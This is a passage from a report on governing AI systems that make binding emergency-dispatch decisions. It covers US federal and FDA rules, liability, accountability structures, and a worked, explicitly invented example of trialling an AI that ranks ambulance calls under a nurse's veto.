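Before deploying such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world results. If the vendor withholds the model, the agency can query it and examine the answers. The agency must also complete an impact assessment comparing the expected benefit with its existing process. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system reviews the assessment, and a named person signs to accept the risk. After deployment, the agency must monitor the system, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. People affected must have access to a timely human review and an appeal "when appropriate". Agencies had a year from April 2025 to document all this, and must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply.

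OMB accepts that some AI will act without human approval. A footnote gives the example of a safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm, where requiring a person to approve the action would be impracticable. The agency must still decide who oversees such a system and who is accountable for it. The example fits an earthquake alert that opens fire station doors much better than it fits an evacuation order.

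The memorandum gives agencies a lot of discretion. It sets no maximum error rate or minimum number of cases, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement after finding in writing that meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Emergency managers could argue in almost any disaster that a requirement would impede critical operations, and the official who grants the waiver is also responsible for promoting AI adoption. However, the officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid, and the agency must publish a summary of the reasons.

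Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt from the minimum practices, although agencies must apply them where practicable. People should be able to opt out of a pilot when possible, but someone calling for an ambulance can hardly decide whether to take part in one. An emergency agency should not use this exemption for a trial in which the AI has decision authority.

The Department of Homeland Security's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) listed 10 uses for FEMA, which is part of the department, and 75 for Customs and Border Protection in January 2025. The department itself judges whether each use is high-impact. FedScoop found that in a later edition the department often listed uses as "presumed high-impact" but then determined that they were not, which exempts them from the extra safeguards. FedScoop also reported that when the department revised that edition, it downgraded a Customs and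 Border Protection tool for travellers in this way without giving a reason. An inventory entry is therefore weak evidence that a use is harmless.

M-25-21 does not cover systems that follow only human-written rules, and the EU Act's definition of AI has a similar exclusion. Software like London's 1992 dispatch system or Stanford's vaccine formula could fall outside both. An agency should apply its own standard to any software that makes binding decisions, because a faulty rule is just as dangerous to patients when a person wrote it.

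### Time-critical medical software

Software that assesses patients may also count as a medical device, which brings it under regulation by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Congress exempted software that supports clinicians' decisions if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

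FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026) says that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet this criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for such a review. It adds that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. Its examples of software that remains a device include an alarm for stroke or sepsis and a program that indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre. FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for one kind of program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble, but it does intend to enforce them for a version that predicts an event within 24 hours.

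FDA's 2022 guidance addressed time-critical use under the third criterion, which concerns whether software supports a clinician's judgement or replaces it. The January revision moved it to the fourth, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the overall approach stayed the same and that FDA still has not defined "time critical".

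The guidance is not binding, and it does not settle whether software that only orders a queue of 911 calls is a device. A vendor whose product estimates each caller's risk of stroke should ask FDA before selling it. FDA's reasoning is useful outside medicine too, because FDA does not treat software as merely advisory just because a clinician is present.

### State and local control rooms

Most American 911 centres belong to cities and counties, which M-25-21 does not cover. Some states have their own rules. Since 2024, for example, Connecticut has required its state agencies to assess an AI system's impact before using it, but a law about state agencies may not apply to local 911 centres.

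Dispatch standards mostly don't cover whether software makes correct decisions. A well-known standard from NENA, a US association for 911 professionals, is that centres should answer 90 percent of calls within 15 seconds. A centre could meet it even if its software sent ambulances to the wrong addresses. Until a state or professional body sets a more specific standard, a county can voluntarily adopt M-25-21's practices and write its own thresholds.

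### Who could be sued

If the family of the woman who fell wants compensation, they could try to sue the agency, the supervisor on shift or the vendor, but in the United States each may have a defence.

If a federal agency ran the software, the family could bring a claim under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which covers negligence by government employees. Software is not an employee, so they would have to show that a person was negligent in choosing, configuring or supervising it. The Act also excludes "discretionary functions", meaning choices that involve judgement and rest on policy. This exclusion would probably cover both adopting the software and deciding how to weigh missed emergencies against needless dispatches. The Stafford Act, the main federal disaster relief law, contains a similar exclusion.

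An agency loses this protection if its staff break a specific mandatory rule, because the rule left them no choice to make. For example, a rule that the software must stop when its road data are more than 30 minutes old makes the public safer, but it also gives a family grounds to sue if staff break it. Agencies therefore have a legal incentive to keep operating limits vague, which is a good reason for legislators or regulators to require precise limits instead of leaving each agency to volunteer them.

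Claims against cities and counties depend on state law. Many states shield 911 centres from claims for ordinary negligence, and many courts hold that a government owes emergency protection to the public as a whole and not to any one person. In *Warren v. District of Columbia* (1981), intruders broke into a house in Washington and two women upstairs called the police. The dispatcher gave the call a lower priority than a crime in progress warranted, and the officers who came left without finding the intruders. The women called again, but the police sent nobody. The intruders then held three women for fourteen hours and assaulted them. The court rejected their claims because the police owed them no specific duty. Courts make exceptions, for instance when an official promises help and the caller relies on it, but that exception does not cover a caller who was placed fourth in a queue by software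 and told nothing.

The supervisor usually has legal protection too. If a federal employee is negligent on the job, the government replaces the employee as the defendant, and many states protect staff who act in good faith. Even under these rules, an employer can still dismiss a nurse, and a licensing board can still discipline her.

The vendor is often the most promising defendant, but American courts disagree about when product liability law treats software as a product. Federal contractors have a further defence if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. If officials chose how much weight to give each type of error, a vendor could argue that it had delivered what they ordered.

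The family could therefore lose all three claims even though everyone agrees that the decision was wrong. This can also happen after a human dispatcher's mistake, but when an AI makes the decision, more people can blame one another and the vendor holds most of the evidence.

Claims against vendors are somewhat easier in the EU. A revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, in products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and may presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Claims against the ambulance service still depend on national law.

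An agency can offer a remedy that the law does not require. In North Carolina, cities and counties that buy liability insurance waive immunity up to the amount of their coverage, and an agency elsewhere could ask its state for a similar arrangement. Any such scheme should cover wrong decisions whether a person or the software made them. If families received money for the software's mistakes but not for the nurses', an agency would have a financial reason to keep the nurses in charge even where they made more mistakes.

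### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the nearest operator can take the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the confused pilots put the aircraft into a stall. Pilot error was part of the cause, but automation had also left pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and then returned control to them when the speed sensors had failed.

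Blame can also be shared unevenly when the operator did something wrong. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. Federal investigators criticised Uber's safety culture and its supervision of drivers. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking so that it did not work when Uber's own software was driving. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and was put on probation.

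A nurse with a twenty-second veto could easily end up in the same position. An inquiry would find that the order appeared on her screen and that she did not cancel it. But if planted-error tests had shown that nurses on a busy shift miss 8 in 10 wrong orders, the agency knew when it promoted the software that a nurse would probably miss this one. The agency should therefore state in the promotion file that it will not discipline staff for missing the kinds of error that its tests showed they usually miss. It could still discipline a nurse who had left her desk or ignored an alarm.

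A common and correct reply to Elish's argument is that someone still has to answer for a wrong decision. If the agency excuses the nurse because the software decided, the family has no one to hold responsible, since software cannot be held accountable. But the person who answers need not be the one nearest the decision. The official who approved the software's promotion is a better candidate, because that official could have demanded more tests, set tighter limits or refused. Incident command already holds officials responsible in this way when they delegate authority to a commander.

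Answering for a decision means explaining it publicly, correcting what went wrong and accepting consequences for a careless approval. It does not have to include personal liability for every error, because officials who could be ruined by any software failure would be unlikely to approve even software that saves lives overall.

### An accountability structure

The law already supplies parts of a workable structure. The last column of the table is a proposal.

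| | EU AI Act, from December 2027 | M-25-21, US federal agencies | What an agency should add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Trained overseers with authority | A signature accepting the risk | One official for each decision, with the power and budget to stop the AI |
| Logs | Kept for at least six months | Traceability where possible | Tamper-evident logs, kept until the deadline for legal claims has passed |
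| Investigation | Provider reports serious incidents | Internal review before deployment | Outside investigators after serious harm |
| Notice and appeal | An explanation on request | Human review and appeal when appropriate | Notice to those harmed, even if they do not ask |
| Vendor | Duties on design, testing and documentation | Recommended contract terms | Enforceable duties to disclose faults and preserve old versions |

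The owner needs real power, or the agency will only have shifted the blame to someone more senior who also lacks control. A deputy manager who signs because the software has already been bought cannot sensibly answer for it. The owner should receive every adverse test result directly, which the London Ambulance Service's board did not in 1992. When the owner leaves, the successor should either sign the file or suspend the AI.

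**The logs** should let an outsider reconstruct a decision. The agency should keep recording what it saved during silent running, which was the inputs, software version, output and staff choices. It should also record the age of each input, the error weights and other settings, what appeared on the nurse's screen and for how long, and the name of anyone who overrode the order. Without the screen record, nobody could tell whether the nurse rejected good advice or never saw it.

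The computer can make a log tamper-evident by calculating a short code, called a hash, from each entry combined with the hash of the entry before it. If someone later alters the entry for 2:14 a.m., its hash no longer matches, and neither do any of the later ones. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash, so the agency should send the latest one to an outside body, such as the state auditor, every hour. Only entries made since the last hash was sent could then be changed undetected. Hashes cannot show that an entry was true when the computer wrote it or that no call was left out, so auditors should also compare the log with the telephone company's records.

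Six months is too short a time to keep such logs, because a family has two years to file a claim under the Federal Tort Claims Act and may take months to learn that software was involved. A US federal agency also can't count on records law to preserve everything. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. Relying on the platform's output in a decision may create one, but some of those records are "transitory", and agencies can destroy them when they no longer need them. The agency should set the retention period in the promotion file before the first live decision. Because the logs contain health information, it should also restrict who can read them and record each access.

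An investigation should start automatically after any death or serious injury to which the AI's choice may have contributed. Neither the vendor nor the owner should choose the investigators. A small county could ask a state office or a neighbouring service to provide them. The investigators need the exact software version and data to rerun the decision. American air accident investigations are a useful model because they look for causes, and the law keeps the board's conclusions out of damages lawsuits. With that protection, staff can admit that they had stopped reading the AI's recommendations. Families should still be able to use the logs in court, or the protection for honest witnesses would give the agency another way to avoid liability.

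**Notice and appeal** have to fit the speed of the decision. Nobody can appeal an ambulance dispatch before it happens, and a recorded message about AI at the start of each call would waste seconds. A waiting caller needs a way to reach a person who can change the call's priority, for example by ringing back if the patient gets worse. For slower decisions, such as which villages get water tomorrow, a local official could appeal to the logistics chief the same day.

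The agency should tell patients or families if a binding AI decision may have contributed to serious harm, and explain how to ask for a review. Waiting for complaints is not enough, because the woman who fell, or her family, would have no way of knowing that software had ranked another caller above her. The agency should also publish a list of the decisions its software makes, with the owner's name and the latest audit results.

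**The vendor's duties** belong in the contract, because an investigator may have no other way to get the vendor's evidence. OMB recommends terms that protect government data from use in training commercial products without permission and that avoid dependence on one supplier. It also encourages agencies to keep testing what they buy and to check that the vendor has not trained its system on the test data. An agency giving an AI decision authority should go further and require the vendor to:

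- warn every customer within a day of finding a dangerous fault in any customer's system
- keep each version that made live decisions in working order until the deadline for claims has passed
- give investigators access to records and engineers, without using trade secrecy as a reason to refuse
- carry enough insurance to pay for harm caused by its own defects

Some vendors will charge more for these terms or decline to bid. The maker of the IDx-DR eye test accepts liability for its results by contract, so such terms are commercially possible for at least one narrow, well-tested system. If a vendor offers software for binding use but won't let anyone examine its failures, the agency should use it only for advice.

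## A worked decision: ranking ambulance calls during a shortage

Suppose a dispatch centre often has more patients waiting than ambulances available, and its managers want an AI to choose which low-priority patient gets the next free ambulance. As in the Swedish ambulance trial, these patients need an ambulance but not lights and sirens. The centre and its figures are invented for illustration, though some of the figures resemble the trial's.

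The managers put their case in a promotion file, which collects the evidence, the limits and the names of those responsible. British health services already write similar documents, called clinical safety cases. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues, 2022) describes a plan for one covering software that listens for cardiac arrests in calls to the Welsh Ambulance Service. The team would list the hazards, turn each into a requirement, and test the software against the requirements in a simulated control room. A safety case usually argues that a system is acceptably safe, but the paper also suggests the more modest aim of making the remaining risk explicit. That aim suits a promotion file because managers learn more from "up to five serious errors a year" than from "safe".

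Under NHS guidance, organisations should do their own clinical risk assessment and should not adopt technology that fails the health service's standards. But the current standards date from 2018, and focus groups in NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* named AI governance as a gap, so the centre has to choose its own thresholds.

### The decision and its limits

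The AI would choose which waiting low-priority adult gets the next free ambulance. Nurses would still decide who needs an ambulance and how urgently, and the AI could not assign the vehicle reserved for emergencies.

The Swedish trial excluded shortages in which location or conditions at the scene, such as a patient lying outdoors in the cold, affected the choice. It also excluded calls that came in more than 30 minutes apart. The centre adopts these exclusions as operating limits.

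The invented centre changes one part of the Swedish procedure: its software starts a comparison in every shortage, and a dispatcher who sets one aside records the reason. In the Swedish trial, dispatchers started each comparison themselves. Spangler and colleagues report that the dispatchers compared 4,207 patients in a period when 12,650 waited more than half an hour. The trial may therefore have missed many shortages, and those may have differed from the ones it included.

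### Results of silent running

The AI ran silently for about seven months and ranked the patients in 1,200 shortages. Ambulance crews later measured the patients' vital signs, which showed who had been at highest risk.

| | Staff right | Staff wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 600 | 216 | 816 (68%) |
| AI wrong | 120 | 264 | 384 (32%) |
| Total | 720 (60%) | 480 (40%) | 1,200 |

Only the 336 episodes in which one was right and the other wrong can separate the AI from the staff. The AI was right in 216 of them and the staff in 120, so the AI's gain is 96 episodes in 1,200, or 8 percentage points. The standard error is:

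√(216 + 120 − 96²/1,200) / 1,200 = 1.5 percentage points

The 95 percent interval is therefore about 5 to 11 points. At 2,000 episodes a year, the AI would put the sickest patient first in about 160 more episodes, with an interval of about 100 to 220.

The centre also counts catastrophic misrankings, which are choices that put someone who could safely wait ahead of a patient whose call record already showed an immediate threat to life. Blinded reviewers found none among the AI's choices. By the failure-free formula, the true rate could still be as high as 0.25 percent, or 5 a year. The centre had decided beforehand to tolerate no more than 1 in 1,000, or 2 a year. Showing that the AI meets that limit takes about 3,000 episodes without a catastrophic misranking.

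Suppose the reviewers also found two catastrophic misrankings by staff. A difference of two against none could easily be chance, though a manager could argue from it that the AI is already the safer choice and that people will die while the service waits for 3,000 episodes. A software fault could also recur in every similar call until someone noticed it, whereas a tired nurse's mistake usually ends with her shift.

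The clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because few low-priority patients are close to death. Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues (2019), in *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting*, found that 0.7 percent of such patients in Uppsala died within two days. At that rate, with a little over two patients per episode, the centre's record would contain about 19 patients this close to death. Even if the AI made no catastrophic error with any of the 19, its catastrophic error rate for such patients could be up to 15 percent. The centre should report that figure beside the 0.25 percent.

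### Results for each group

In 60 of the episodes, at least one caller needed an interpreter. Staff were right in 36 of these and the AI in 33, which makes the AI 5 percentage points worse. The interval for that difference runs from 20 points worse to 10 points better, too wide to tell whether the AI is worse for these callers. Narrowing it to 5 points either way would take about 530 such episodes, which is more than five years' worth. The centre leaves these episodes to staff, has the AI keep ranking them silently, and asks neighbouring services to share records.

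Two papers support this caution. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) lists language barriers among the common reasons that one system missed cardiac arrests. *Information governance as a socio-technical process* reports that the Welsh Ambulance Service wanted local assurance because earlier evaluations of its software came from densely populated cities, while much of Wales is rural and some callers speak Welsh.

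Before it sees the results, the centre should list the groups it will check. In the Swedish trial, the risk score did not fully capture the risk of patients with fever or difficulty breathing, two of the 41 call types tested. With 41 tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce about two such findings. The list should include age, because the risk scores in *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting* tended to underestimate the two-day risk of death in the oldest quarter of patients.

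### Testing the veto

The managers propose that the ambulance go where the AI sends it unless a nurse cancels within 90 seconds. A 20-second window would leave no time to consult the nurse who took the call. Swedish dispatchers who saw the model's advice took a median of 96 seconds to consult and send the ambulance. The patients they chose had typically waited about half an hour already, so a 90-second window would add little delay.

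In simulated shifts at peak load, the centre planted 60 catastrophic orders among many sound ones. Some involved severe allergic reactions, which need a fast ambulance but often little hospital care, so a score trained on hospital outcomes may rank them too low. Nurses cancelled 45 of the 60, or 75 percent, with an interval of 63 to 84 percent.

If the AI made 5 catastrophic errors a year, the highest rate consistent with its record, nurses would have to catch at least 3 of them, or 60 percent, to stay within the tolerance of 2. At 63 percent, the bottom of the interval for their catch rate, about 1.9 errors a year would get through. The nurses pass narrowly, and they may be less watchful on live shifts, where such errors are much rarer.

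They also cancelled about 3 percent of the sound orders. If they did the same on live calls, the centre would lose roughly 2 of the 8 points it hopes to gain.

### What the centre decides

The evidence justifies a trial in which the AI has limited authority. The centre approves it on these terms:

- For the first month, a nurse approves every order, so that staff can find faults in the screens and procedures.
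- After that, the centre draws lots for each shift. On half the shifts, the AI's order takes effect unless a nurse cancels it within 90 seconds. On the rest, staff choose without seeing the AI's output.
- The AI decides only within the written limits, and only when ambulance positions are less than five minutes old.
- The duty manager on each shift supervises the AI, and anyone dispatching can suspend it. The head of operations signs the written delegation, which expires at the review.
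- The trial stops the same day if a catastrophic order reaches a patient. If a nurse cancels such an order, it still counts against the AI at the review.
- The review takes place at 3,000 episodes, including the first 1,200.

The remaining 1,800 episodes should take about 11 months. In Sweden, patients could withdraw their data, and the researchers lost one shortage in six that way. If the centre's patients can also withdraw and do so at that rate, it would need about 13 months.

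To pass, the AI shifts must be less than 2 points worse than the others, even at the lower end of the 95 percent interval. If the real gain is 6 points, nearly 800 episodes under each arrangement would give about a 90 percent chance of passing.

The centre does not let the AI decide unsupervised because, without the veto, all 5 of those possible errors could reach patients. But using the AI on only half the shifts gives up as many as 80 better choices a year, and the file should list that loss next to the risk the restriction avoids.

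The centre could not cite the Swedish trial instead of running its own. Lee and colleagues had rated the Swedish trial, one of only two randomised trials among the 18 studies they found, at high risk of bias. The Swedish researchers had also warned in 2019 that their models would probably not work well if other services applied them directly, and advised training new models on local records.

### Findings that would change the decision

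If patients over 80 did clearly worse on AI shifts, the centre would return their episodes to staff, even if results had improved overall. If most of the waiting patients were over 80, the AI would have little left to decide, and the centre should end the trial.

Nurses may stop checking the AI's orders, so the centre repeats the planted-error test every three months. If nurses caught only 24 of 60 planted errors, as many as 3 catastrophic errors a year could get through, and the AI would again need approval for every order. If nurses start cancelling fewer live orders, the centre has reason to run the test early.

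**The vendor updates the model.** At 2,000 episodes a year, no single version would reach 3,000 if the vendor retrained the model annually. But the centre shouldn't refuse all updates, because a model may need retraining. The Swedish researchers retrained theirs early in the trial after signs that it might be getting worse. The centre therefore replays the stored episodes on each new version and restarts the count if reviewers find a dangerous new choice.

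*Predicting Critical Outcomes in Suspected Cardiopulmonary Emergencies Using Dispatch Narratives* tested a model on calls from a later year, when the rate of critical outcomes differed from that in its training data. The 10 percent of calls it rated riskiest still included 32 percent of the critical outcomes, but its probabilities were slightly less accurate overall than giving every patient the average risk. An AI that only ranks patients might still work after such a shift, but a rule that lets it decide above a fixed level of risk or confidence could fail.

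### The request to tag mass-casualty patients

Encouraged by these results, the managers also ask to let the AI assign triage tags at mass-casualty incidents. The centre should refuse, because the AI's record on this task covers only two incidents and 90 patients, even though it contains no serious error.

If the 90 patients were independent tests, the record would rule out a serious error rate above about 3 percent. But patients at one crash share the same smoke, noise and faulty sensors. With 45 patients per incident and a correlation of 0.05 between their errors, the 90 patients provide about as much evidence as 28 independent ones, and the limit rises to 10 percent. If each incident succeeds or fails as a whole, the limit is 78 percent. If 12 of the patients needed a red tag and the AI found them all, it could still be missing as many as 22 percent of such patients.

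Even a longer record would not reveal wrong black tags, for the reason given earlier. The 1,200 ambulance episodes don't help, because the patients, the information and the choice were all different.

The centre also has little evidence from elsewhere to draw on. *AI in Disaster Medicine* (Peralta, Msheik and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 168 studies and found 10 about mass-casualty incidents. Only 2 of the 168 reported prospective real-world testing. Evidence on human methods is also limited. *Management of mass casualty incidents* screened 4,225 records for its latest update and included 25 studies.

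The managers' best argument is that the current methods are poor. DARPA's *Transforming Combat Casualty Care* states that these methods cannot reliably predict who needs life-saving care first. This is a good reason to test alternatives, but it does not show that this AI is better.

DARPA's own contest suggests a more suitable role for machines. The final of its *systems competition* tests how well they find casualties, assess them and measure their vital signs in staged scenarios. In a separate exercise, machines and medics work together. *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026) reports that the University of Maryland's RoboScout team won $1.5 million with drones and Spot robots. The win shows that the team did better than its rivals, but it is little evidence of how often its machines would mis-tag a patient at a real train crash.

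Clinicians would still assign every triage tag, but the centre could let its AI collect vital signs and prompt a paramedic to reassess a patient who is getting worse. It could also test the AI in exercises alongside its own crews.

### Checklist for a promotion file

| Requirement | Evidence | Who signs | What revokes or suspends authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named decision, with a legal basis | Written options, exclusions and error weights | Senior official, after legal advice | Use for any other decision |
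| Baseline | Staff results on the same cases, including busy shifts | Clinical lead | A change in staffing or procedure that makes it out of date |
| Better choices than staff | Silent running with blinded review | Reviewer with no tie to the vendor | Results below the baseline |
| No group made worse off | Results and case counts for groups named in advance | Clinical lead | A clear loss for any group, which returns its cases to staff |
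| Serious failures rare enough | Clean cases measured against a tolerance set in advance | Independent statistician | A serious error that reaches a patient |
| A human check that works | Planted errors caught at peak load | Training manager | A catch rate below the set level |
| Safe behaviour under faults | Full-load exercises with stale data and lost connections | Operations manager | A failed exercise, or data older than the limit |
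| Supervision and fallback | Written delegation and a rehearsed manual procedure | Head of operations | An empty supervisor's post, or an expired delegation |
| One approved version | Replay of stored cases and a contract that bars unapproved updates | Technical lead | Any update the agency has not approved |
| Accountability | Complete logs, outside investigators and a way to notify families | Official who owns the decision | Missing logs, or a vendor that withholds evidence |
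| Review | Date or case count, with pass and fail results set in advance | Official who owns the decision | A missed review |
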